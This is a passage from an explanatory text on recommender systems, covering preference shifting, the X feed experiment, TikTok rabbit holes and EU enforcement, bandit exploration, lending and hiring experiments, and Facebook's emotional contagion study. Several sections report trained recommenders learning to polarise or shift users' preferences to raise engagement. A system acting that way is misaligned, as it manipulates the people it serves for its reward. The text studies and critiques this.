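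Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Drawing on studies of social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that posts from the opposing side push people further towards their own, so in the simulation these posts raise a user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

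A Q-learning recommender learned to use this effect. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to learn their preferences. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user, so it mostly showed them centrist posts. It also used this strategy with users who were not part of its training.

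Showing the strongly left-wing user some right-wing posts first can increase total clicks. If the recommender did not influence the user, 30 left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the user's click rate to 75%, they would bring 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 posts would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

However, a much cruder rule performed about as well as the trained system in the simulation. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a mostly harmless one was available. But it also means a designer might be able to prohibit the polarising strategy without losing much performance. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the crude rule's ten random recommendations include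 about three from the opposing side, so it also benefits from some polarisation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation shows that a recommender can learn to tamper with users, but shows less about how this would happen in reality. They built the polarising effect into the simulation, and nothing outside the feed influenced the simulated users. They also used a simple form of Q-learning that provably finds the best strategy for its environment, whereas the neural networks in commercial systems might not find it. And some of the largest deployments of reinforcement learning, such as Kuaishou's OneRec, do not optimise long-term reward.

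Rewarding the recommender for matching the user's initial preferences would remove the gain from changing them, but it would also discourage the system from adapting when those preferences change for reasons unrelated to the feed. If a user became interested in politics through friends, the system would keep recommending too little political content.

### Comparing a feed with a "natural" one

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking a recommender for unwanted influence before launch. A model learns from past sessions how users' choices depended on what they had already seen. Because the data don't show preferences directly, the researchers have to assume a link between preferences and choices, namely that users are more likely to pick items they would value more. The developer can then simulate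 how the same users' preferences would change under a new recommender and compare those changes with ones that seem safe.

The distance between the two is the value of the items that users choose under their new preferences, minus the value of the same items under the safe ones:

D = Σ E[value under new preferences − value under safe preferences]

In the cooking example, if we use the chance of a click to measure value, ten political videos are worth 5.25 under the user's new tastes and 3.0 under the original ones, so D is 2.25. For ten cooking videos, D is zero.

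Carroll and colleagues use two kinds of safe preferences. One is the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call "natural preference shifts", is the preferences the user would develop if the recommender picked items at random. To penalise influence, they train the recommender to maximise the sum of its items' values under the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

The method was tested on simulated users who became more predictable if their preferences moved in certain directions, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift those preferences. The table shows the value of the chosen items per session under each set of preferences.

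| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender achieved the most engagement, but with items that users would not initially have valued at all. The one-step recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less, which is a further reason not to rely on short-sightedness for protection. The penalty largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which left the penalised system with less engagement than the one-step recommender. A company that decides what to launch by engagement would probably reject the penalised system.

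These figures come from recommenders trained with access to the simulated users' true behaviour. In practice a developer would have only the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon recommender on that model without a penalty, the three values added up to 3.36, but the model's estimate was 7.17. With the penalty, the true total was 15.52 and the model's estimate was 15.15. The model ranked the two systems correctly but greatly underestimated how much the worse one had changed the simulated users' preferences. Developers cannot look up real users' true preferences, so they could not discover such an error that way.

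### Can a baseline be neutral?

Carroll and colleagues would like to know how people's preferences would develop if they could consider everything on offer and choose freely. Nobody can do that, so the researchers use random recommendations as a baseline, which at least removes the recommender's own choices. But random recommendations reflect what is in the library. If half of the videos in the cooking example are political, about five of ten random recommendations will be political, and these too will make the user more interested in politics. Under the resulting "natural" preferences, ten political videos are worth 4.1 and ten cooking videos 4.0, so the baseline would favour the political feed, which changes the user more.

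The library of available content also depends on earlier recommendations, because people make what the algorithm promotes, as BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook. A user's initial preferences can reflect earlier recommendations too, if the user has spent years on the platform. Measuring change from those preferences would also penalize a music service for introducing somebody to jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that nobody wants a system that actively keeps people's preferences static.

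Krueger and colleagues point out that people's preferences should be able to change through good arguments or evidence. This suggests judging an influence by how it works rather than by how much it changes someone. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition takes this approach, covering recommenders whose behaviour depends on changing the user. But it would also cover a music service that plays unfamiliar jazz because the listener will probably grow to love it, and many listeners would be grateful for that. Another test is whether users would endorse the change if they understood how it came about. The jazz recommender would pass, but an influence can itself lead users to endorse it. For example, someone whose feed has taught them to despise the other political party may be glad to have learned it.

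A baseline is easier to justify as a way to flag possible harm than as a definition of harm. Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from their baseline as a reason to investigate the recommender, and they expect some false alarms. Someone still has to decide whether each change in users is acceptable, and a platform that profits from the change is poorly placed to decide alone.

### What happened when X users switched the algorithm on

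Simulations cannot show how much real feeds change people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that tested this without X's cooperation. X let its users choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study's two surveys were both completed by 4,965 people.

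Before the study, 1,206 of these people had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, which is the default. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately. The table gives these effects in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed on their old feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
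|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. The group that switched off was about three times as large, so a small sample does not explain the difference. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), a modest change over a short period of seven weeks.

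The researchers detected no effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The estimate for these outcomes was precise and close to zero. They also found no significant change in wellbeing. The shift in opinions seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

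The researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average received nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed, while the share of liberal posts was almost the same (33.0% and 32.0%). The feeds differed more in their sources than in their political balance. News organisations accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic feed, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3% and the share from entertainment accounts from 42.4% to 51.6%.

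The accounts that people follow may explain why the effect was not reversible. Among the 2,387 participants whose followed accounts the researchers collected, those who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists afterwards but no more liberal accounts, while those who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. As a result, the algorithm had a lasting influence on the chronological feed. The researchers worked out that, at the end of the study, this feed would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. Milli and colleagues could only raise this influence as a possible problem for their earlier comparison of Twitter's feeds.

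This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers randomised which feed people saw but not which accounts they followed, so they cannot establish how much of the change in opinion came from the newly followed accounts. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older, more often college-educated and more likely to use X for news than the rest. Adjusting for these characteristics did not remove the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but people who change a default may also react differently to an algorithm in ways that the surveys did not record.

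The result applies only to X in the summer of 2023, about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences and that X can change its algorithm at any time. But the slant may not have begun with Musk, since an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

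The X experiment does not show that the algorithm was seeking to change its users. That would require evidence that it would have made different recommendations if people's opinions could not change. A model that only predicts likes and replies could produce the same result if posts by conservative activists attract a lot of reactions and some readers find them persuasive. The experiments on other platforms do not show this intent either, because they measure a feed's effects on people, which could be side effects of an objective that does not include political opinions.

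### Null results on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Before the X experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no political effect. In the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, academics working with Meta also measured users' political views around the US election. Gauthier and colleagues recount that the political content these users saw changed substantially, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. Other studies of Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, although users saw many posts from people who agreed with them.

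The Meta experiment tested the effect of switching the algorithm off. The X experiment also found no political effect from switching it off, so the two studies agree where they overlap. If Facebook's algorithm had already led people to follow certain accounts, they would still follow most of them after three months on a chronological feed. The null result shows that a chronological feed is a weak remedy for people who already use a platform, but it is poor evidence that the algorithm never influenced them.

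It is also possible that Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms had little influence on politics. X has an unusually political audience, and Gauthier and colleagues call for experiments that switch an algorithm on at other platforms. Experiments in which people left Facebook offer some indirect evidence. Leaving reduced political polarisation in 2018. In 2020, it appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for significance. These results fit the explanation from X, because people who leave a platform lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. But they also lose everything else on the platform, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

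Changing a feed can affect polarisation when the change targets polarisation directly. In an experiment published in 2025, another independent team used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds, which changed how participants felt about the opposing party. This is compatible with the result from Gauthier and colleagues, who compared two complete feeds that differ in many ways at once and only slightly in their political balance. Demoting a specific kind of post is therefore a more promising remedy for a platform than a chronological feed.

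A common fear is that YouTube's recommendations lead people step by step into a "rabbit hole" of extreme videos. According to Gauthier and colleagues, studies of YouTube's and Google's algorithms have found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with. These findings count against the idea that recommenders routinely isolate people politically. They are less relevant to whether a feed can harm a vulnerable person by showing them too much of something that is harmless in small amounts.

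### Rabbit holes and compulsive use

A feed can create this second kind of rabbit hole without changing the user's tastes or planning ahead. Suppose 5% of a feed is sad videos, and a user watches each of them for twice as long as other videos. After every session, the system sets sad videos' share of the feed to their share of the user's viewing time. That share rises to 9.5%, 17%, 30%, 46% and 63% over five sessions, while the user's interest in sad videos stays the same. If the user resets the share to 5%, it returns to 63% after another five sessions.

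A recommender that maximises viewing time can harm users' mood as a side effect, because its objective doesn't include mood. It can also lead to compulsive use, because the objective doesn't distinguish between someone who enjoys the videos and someone who wants to stop but can't, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content.

Randomised experiments leave little doubt that ranking affects how much people use an app. Switching on X's algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, and even boosting sleep reminders on the Chinese platform raised late-night viewing. Neither experiment shows whether this heavier use reflected a loss of self-control, because neither measured how much people had wanted to use the app.

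The evidence on mental health is even less clear. The null result for wellbeing on X comes from a randomised experiment, but the participants were adults with an average age of about 50, and much of the content on X is political. The result therefore reveals very little about teenagers who watch hundreds of short videos about dieting. The experiment also compared two ways of ordering a feed, so it cannot show whether using X at all is good or bad for people.

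*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old boy who killed himself in February 2022, after his feed had shown him one video after another about sadness and suicide. In August 2026, US senators demanded answers from the company. A single death cannot establish what the missing safeguards would have changed, but comparing the whole control group with other users could show whether the safeguards reduced exposure, and perhaps harm.

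### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act treats such harms as risks that very large online platforms must manage. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 requires these platforms to assess diligently how the design of their services, including recommender systems, may create or worsen risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

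The European Commission, which enforces these duties, issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The first, in February, criticised the app's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. The second, in July, concerned the protection of minors. The third, on 6 November, concerned the recommender behind the "For You" feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* states that the feed recommends more of whatever type of content a user interacts with. The Commission considers this harmful when it leads to endless and repeated exposure to subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

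Officials told journalists that, to their knowledge, this was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world. They had deliberately focused on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Each may be harmless, but officials argued that watching hundreds or thousands in a row damages mental wellbeing. Content moderation would not solve this problem, because a moderator who checked each video separately would find nothing to remove.

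Martin reports that the investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They found that the company had identified some of the risks itself but had not analysed them properly. In the Commission's view, TikTok's attempt to vary the feed, which it calls "dispersion", does not work, refreshing the feed helps only for a short time, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. A refresh would be expected to wear off because the system keeps learning from the same viewing habits, as in the example of the sad videos.

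TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and respond. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its global annual revenue. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), this is the fifth preliminary finding in the proceedings against TikTok. The German digital rights group complains that there have been no far-reaching consequences so far, although the Commission could already intervene.

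The Commission's public evidence is stronger on exposure than on harm. Watching many sad videos may worsen a person's mood, but people who already feel low may also watch more of them, and an analysis of videos alone cannot separate the two effects. Outside researchers also cannot check the results, because the Commission has kept its specific testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. The legal case does not depend entirely on whether the videos cause harm, because Articles 34 and 35 concern what a platform does about a risk. A company that knew of a plausible danger to minors and failed to investigate it properly could be in breach even if scientists still disagreed about the size of the effect.

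The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch. It proposed a similar rule in the KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, which would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials said their investigation of TikTok directly inspired this rule and that they were also looking at other platforms.

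In the example of the sad videos, such a change would break the loop unless the user asked for more of them. But a teenager with an eating disorder may well ask for videos about dieting, so a platform that follows explicit wishes would still need to limit repetition. The proposed ban on relying "solely" on engagement could also be weak, because large platforms' formulas already include other signals, and a platform could add a survey prediction with a tiny weight that barely changes the order of its videos.

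## Learning by experimenting on people

A recommender that shows only items it already rates highly collects no data on the items it has underrated, just as the police in the earlier example learned nothing new about the district they did not patrol. The usual remedy is exploration, which means taking an action with an uncertain result in order to learn from it. The bedtime campaign may have done this by accident when it put celebrity clips into feeds that had rarely contained them. Many platforms deliberately run such trials on their users.

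### Choosing between the known and the unknown

Researchers call this choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about each one only by playing it. The machine with the best record so far is the safest choice for the next coin, but another machine may be better. The standard measure of performance is regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time:

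regret = Σ (expected reward of the best option − expected reward of the chosen option)

The simplest method picks a random option some fixed share of the time, such as 1%. This wastes trials on options that the system already knows to be bad. An algorithm called LinUCB directs the trials to options it is unsure about. Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Online Matching*, describe how it works and how they adapted it for YouTube:

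1. The system describes the user with a list of numbers, x.
2. It gives each video a score, which is the estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty: xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).
3. It shows the video with the highest score and records the reward r, for example 1 for a like and 0 otherwise.
4. It updates its records for that video only: A becomes A + xxᵀ, b becomes b + rx, and the new θ is A⁻¹b.

The matrix A starts as the identity matrix and grows as more users see the video, which shrinks the bonus. The constant α sets how much the system explores. If all users are alike, so that x is always 1, the estimate is likes / (views + 1) and the bonus is α / √(views + 1).

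Say 99 users have seen video A and 40 of them liked it, while three have seen video B and one liked it. With α = 1, A scores 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 and B scores 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75. The system shows B, even though its estimated reward is lower. If the next four users do not like B, its score falls to about 0.48 and the system goes back to A. Those four users got a worse video, and later users benefit from what the system learned.

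Thompson sampling, another common method, draws a random value for each video from the range that is plausible given the data, then shows the video with the highest value. The range is wide for a video with few views, so such a video sometimes draws the highest value and is shown.

### What exploration costs on video platforms

YouTube's users upload millions of videos a day, too many to try each one on everybody. Yi and colleagues grouped users with similar tastes into 15,000 to 30,000 clusters and tried new videos only on clusters that seemed likely to enjoy them. They excluded videos that failed trust-and-safety checks or minimum quality standards. The system ran these trials on at most 2% of traffic, which it reshuffled often, and placed the trial video in a fixed position on the screen. Videos that did well then became candidates for everyone else's recommendations.

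In the larger of two versions, "satisfied engagement" fell by 0.19% in the exploration traffic and rose by 0.15% in the rest. Engagement with new videos rose by 8.33%. Daily active users were also 0.04% higher in a comparison over several weeks. Yi and colleagues multiply the loss by the small share of traffic used for exploration and conclude that the gain far outweighs the loss. By that calculation, the platform lost about 0.004% and gained about 0.147%.

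That calculation is right for YouTube's total, but it can hide a large loss to a few people. If 1% of users get exploratory results that are 20% worse, the platform's total falls by only 0.2%. YouTube's measured loss was only 0.19% even in the exploration traffic, and reshuffling should keep any one user from bearing it for long. But that figure is an average, and it would be the same if one in a hundred of these users had lost 19% and the others nothing. The measure also doesn't count the harm when a video upsets somebody who keeps watching.

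The faster a recommendation system learns, the fewer people see a bad video. A user's reaction typically took 45 minutes to reach YouTube's system. When the engineers added a 40-minute delay, the total reward from trial videos fell by 22.84%, because the system was slower to drop the bad ones.

The benefits of exploration are harder to measure than its drawbacks, because a video that exploration makes popular in one test group soon reaches the other. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) solved this on a short-video platform with billions of users by dividing the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users received recommendations from only 5% of the library. One group's feed reserved places for new and little-seen videos until they had received enough positive reactions. Over the following three months, about 50% more videos in this group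 than in the comparison group reached each of several thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million further positive reactions.

The researchers hid a random part of the video library from some users for four weeks to find out whether users benefit from a larger choice. Fewer of these users were active and satisfied on a given day, and the drop grew over time. The researchers infer that adding discoverable videos would help, but an experiment that removes videos cannot show this directly.

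Su and colleagues also tested a version of Thompson sampling on 0.3% of traffic for six weeks. The number of satisfied daily users rose, and users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics. This is better evidence that exploration can help the people who experience it, but "satisfied" here means that a model predicted a good survey answer. They do not report how the gains and losses were distributed among users.

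### Keeping the losses within a limit

An operator can limit what exploration costs by comparing it with the system already in use, called the baseline. "Conservative" bandit algorithms must keep their total expected reward above a set fraction of what the baseline would have earned:

total reward so far ≥ (1 − a) × baseline's total reward so far

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) requires that, with high probability, the new system's total reward never falls more than a set percentage below what the baseline would have earned by the same step. Suppose the baseline gets half a like per recommendation and the limit is 5%. After 100 recommendations the baseline would have 50 likes, so the new system needs at least 47.5. If an untested video might get no likes, the system can try one in every 20 recommendations.

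Before trying a video, the algorithm adds a pessimistic estimate of its reward to the total so far. If the sum falls below the limit, earlier algorithms return to the baseline's choice until they have accumulated enough reward to explore again. The version by Garcelon and colleagues first looks for another video that meets the limit and might still be better than the baseline's. They simulated many problems of two types, one where the options were unrelated and one where rewards depended on features that the options shared. On the problem of each type where their version had its smallest advantage over an earlier one, it cut regret by 51% for the first type and 38% for the second. The guarantee assumes that rewards depend linearly on the features in the data and that the operator knows, or can estimate, the reward the baseline would have received.

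Garcelon and colleagues also propose checking the limit only at fixed intervals, such as every few days. This leaves more room to explore, since the system can make up early losses before the next check. But the people who gain later may not be the ones who lost earlier. Even the stricter rule applies to the total for all users, so with a = 0.05 it would allow a system to give one user in 20 worthless recommendations every time.

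The Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) waits until it has evidence that a new policy is better. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, start with the existing system and train a new policy on its log. They estimate how the new policy would have performed by giving more weight to rewards from actions that the old system rarely took:

estimated reward = average of r × (new policy's probability of the action) / (old policy's probability of it)

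SEA deploys a new policy only when the lower end of the new policy's estimated reward range is at least as high as the upper end of the current policy's. For example, a system might show video A 90% of the time, with 30% of viewers liking it, and video B 10% of the time, with 40% liking it. Always showing B would raise the reward from 0.31 to 0.40. But after 1,000 recommendations, SEA's range for the new policy runs from about 0.15 to 0.65, so it keeps the current policy. After 20,000, the lower end for the new policy is 0.36 and the upper end for the current one is 0.32, so SEA switches.

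Jagerman and colleagues prove that, at any given time, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is 90% for their choice of δ = 0.05. This guarantee has a problem because SEA trains and checks the new policy on the same log, and such a statistical bound applies only if the policy does not depend on the data used to check it. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method that uses separate data for the check.

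In Jagerman and colleagues' experiments on text classification and simulated clicks on search results, SEA never performed worse than the baseline. When the clicks were nearly random, it never deployed a new policy on two of the three search datasets, so it did not explore. Less cautious methods did learn on those two datasets. On the third, the less cautious method fell below the baseline early on, and SEA avoided this by waiting. A variant that compared plain averages, without the safety margin, also stayed above the baseline and usually improved sooner.

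Methods that learn from a log have particular trouble with new items, because the log contains no reactions to them. Kiyohara and colleagues' first method, Safe OPG, looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward but requires a cautious estimate of that reward to exceed a threshold, which they set at 95% of the existing system's reward. An item that nobody has seen adds nothing to the cautious estimate, so showing it can only lower that estimate. In a simulation based on film ratings, Safe OPG's reward never fell below the threshold, but the method hardly ever recommended a new film.

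Their second method, DEPSUE, deploys several policies in turn and lets later ones fall below the threshold by as much as earlier ones exceeded it. If the threshold is 0.95 and the first policy earns a reward of 1.05, the second needs a cautious estimate of only 0.85, because the two values average 0.95. The researchers tested both methods on a dataset of labelled documents, where choosing a label stood in for recommending an item. The table gives averages over 30 runs, with rewards relative to the existing system.

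| Existing system | Method | Share of new items | Reward | Runs below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 5% random new items | 5.0% | 0.992 | 0 |
| Poor | Safe OPG | 9.1% | 1.094 | 0 |
| Poor | DEPSUE, five deployments | 10.8% | 1.032 | 0 |
| Nearly optimal | 5% random new items | 5.0% | 0.978 | 0 |
| Nearly optimal | Safe OPG | 1.1% | 1.038 | 0 |
| Nearly optimal | DEPSUE, five deployments | 2.4% | 0.968 | 2 |

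DEPSUE did well when the existing system was poor. When that system was nearly optimal, the simple rule of showing random new items 5% of the time explored more and earned more reward. This rule could not break the limit, because a system that follows the baseline 95% of the time keeps at least 95% of the baseline's reward. Kiyohara and colleagues tested neither of their methods on live users.

All these methods define safety as reward relative to the existing system. Jagerman and colleagues explicitly assume that the existing system's actions carry no risk, which they consider reasonable because most companies already have a system in production. The assumption fails for a feed that shows teenagers endless videos about sadness, and an algorithm that preserves 95% of that feed's viewing time may preserve the harm too. A new video that increases viewing by distressing people would also count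 as safe. YouTube's filters are cruder, but they at least exclude some videos for reasons other than low engagement.

An operator could apply the limit to each user separately. With a = 0.05, a user who receives 400 videos a day could then get 20 worthless ones, but someone who applies for a single loan has no later decisions to make up for a bad one.

### People a lender never approves

When a lender refuses a whole group of borrowers, its system can't learn whether they would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. The same problem affects hiring and bail decisions. In bail, for example, nobody observes how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

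In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) works out when a lender should risk lending to such a group. In the model, a repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default costs c and a refusal earns nothing. If the lender knew the group's probability of repayment, p, it would approve everybody when p exceeds c. When it does not know p, the result of each loan also improves its later decisions. The best policy is therefore more lenient at first, and its threshold rises towards c as results accumulate.

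The earlier lender gains 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default. Suppose it believes that a group without credit histories repays either 95% or 80% of the time, with equal probability. The average repayment rate is then 87.5%, and the expected loss is 250 per loan, so a lender that considers only the next loan refuses the group forever. If 100 loans are enough to show which rate is correct, they cost 25,000 on average. The lender can then stop lending if the rate is 80%, or earn an average of 500 on each later loan if it is 95%. With 1,000 later applicants, the expected gain from those later loans is 250,000.

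Wei finds that if the lender values future profits less than present ones, it should permanently stop lending to the group once the results are bad enough, even though they may be due to bad luck. If it cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, it should always keep approving some people. In the model, everyone in a group is identical and the lender learns each outcome before making the next decision, whereas real loans can take years to go bad.

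*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) describes "censoring", in which every later version of a model rejects people with certain characteristics, so their outcomes never enter the data. Unrepresentative training data, a temporary tightening of lending rules, a change in the applicants or inaccurate records can cause this. For example, if 70 of 100 people in a group repay but 28 of them are wrongly recorded as defaulting, the recorded repayment rate is only 42%. A lender that requires a rate of 50% then rejects the whole group, and the next version of the model gets no new data that could reveal the error.

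Retraining did not help in Chien and colleagues' simulations. They removed all successful borrowers in one group, 15% of the population, from the initial data. Over 12 rounds of lending and retraining, the model approved none of the group, compared with 58.6% when the initial data were complete. The problem did not show up in the usual accuracy measure, the chance that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, because the lender could check the model only on people it had approved. On the lender's data, the measure was 0.811 for the model that started with censored data and 0.795 for the one that started with complete data. On a representative sample, the figures were 0.660 and 0.756.

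The researchers tested two remedies. Approving a random 1% of refused applicants raised the group's approval rate to 14.6%. Telling refused applicants what they could change to qualify, known as recourse, raised it to 41.6%, and doing both raised it to 53.0%. The simulation favours recourse, because every applicant follows the advice and, in this version, following it makes them more likely to repay. Recourse also doesn't help applicants refused for a characteristic they cannot change.

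### One hundred loans at random

Random approval can harm borrowers as well as the lender. Suppose a lender randomly approves 100 of the 10,000 people it has refused, and 30 of them default. At the prices above, it earns 70,000 on the repaid loans and loses 270,000 on the others, a net loss of 200,000. A large lender can write that off as research. The 30 borrowers have debts they cannot pay and damaged credit records that may keep them from renting a home or borrowing again. The other 70 have a loan and a better credit record. Without the experiment, the lender would not have given any of the 100 a loan.

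The lender learns that about 70% of the people it refuses would repay. At its prices, that is far too few for it to approve them all, so its refusals were profitable on average. But if the sample is typical, about 6,900 of the 9,900 people it still refuses would have repaid, and the experiment may help to find them. Suppose 20 of the 100 had no credit history and only one of those 20 defaulted. That 5% default rate is below the lender's 10% limit, but with so few loans the true rate could be from under 1% to about 25%. The lender would have to experiment on more people before it could approve the group with confidence. It would need even more loans to assess a group that makes up 1% of those refused, because the 100 loans would include only one member on average.

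Borrowers can turn down the loan, but Chien and colleagues point out that an offer may suggest the lender is confident they can repay. They also tested a version that favours the applicants with the lowest predicted chance of repayment, because ordinary retraining is least likely to reach them. This version corrects some errors faster but puts the most risk on the people most likely to default.

A lender could reduce the harm by offering smaller loans, telling people that the loan is a trial, or not reporting defaults to credit bureaus. Each change also makes the results less informative, because people may repay such loans differently from ordinary ones. The lender could also concentrate on applicants just below its threshold, who are less likely to default than lower-scoring applicants, but it would then learn little about a group that the model scores far below the threshold.

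### Interviews as experiments

A job interview is a much safer experiment, since an unsuccessful candidate usually loses only a few hours. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) studied 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science at a large American company. Its recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

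The researchers trained two models to choose whom to interview. The conventional model picked applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model added a bonus for applicants whose characteristics were unusual in the training data, much as LinUCB does for videos with few views. Both models kept learning from new results.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Estimated share hired |
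|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models selected more applicants who were likely to be hired than the recruiters did. The conventional model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, while the exploring model more than doubled it without a quota. In this case, the people the system experimented on stood to gain. With the exploring model, the company's hiring rate would have been slightly lower than with the conventional one, but still well above the recruiters' rate.

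The hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows whether an applicant who never had an interview would have got the job. Li and colleagues inferred the likely outcome from interviewed applicants with similar applications. That works only if the recruiters did not use relevant information missing from the data. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters had been spotting strengths that the data missed, the applicants chosen by the strictest recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they did not.

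The study used past records, not a live trial, so the exploring model could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed only five of them, it learned from those five. Being hired is also only a proxy for applicant quality, and it reflects the interviewers' biases. The models' scores were more closely related to employees' performance ratings than recruiters' preferences were, but only a few employees had ratings.

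### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

In January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people for a week to find out whether emotions spread through social networks. It left out a share of friends' posts that contained positive words for one group and negative words for another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest change was about one word in a thousand.

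None of the users in the experiment knew about it. The paper argued that they had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. Critics replied that informed consent requires knowing about the particular study and being able to decline it. *Forbes* reported that Facebook had added the word "research" to the policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked on the study, did not put it through a full ethics review because Facebook had collected the data. The journal later published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

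The small average effect is a reasonable defence against the claim that Facebook made hundreds of thousands of people miserable. It doesn't rule out a larger effect on a few people who were already depressed, and the researchers did not try to identify or exclude them. Counting words is also a poor measure of mood, since people who use fewer cheerful words may just be imitating their friends.

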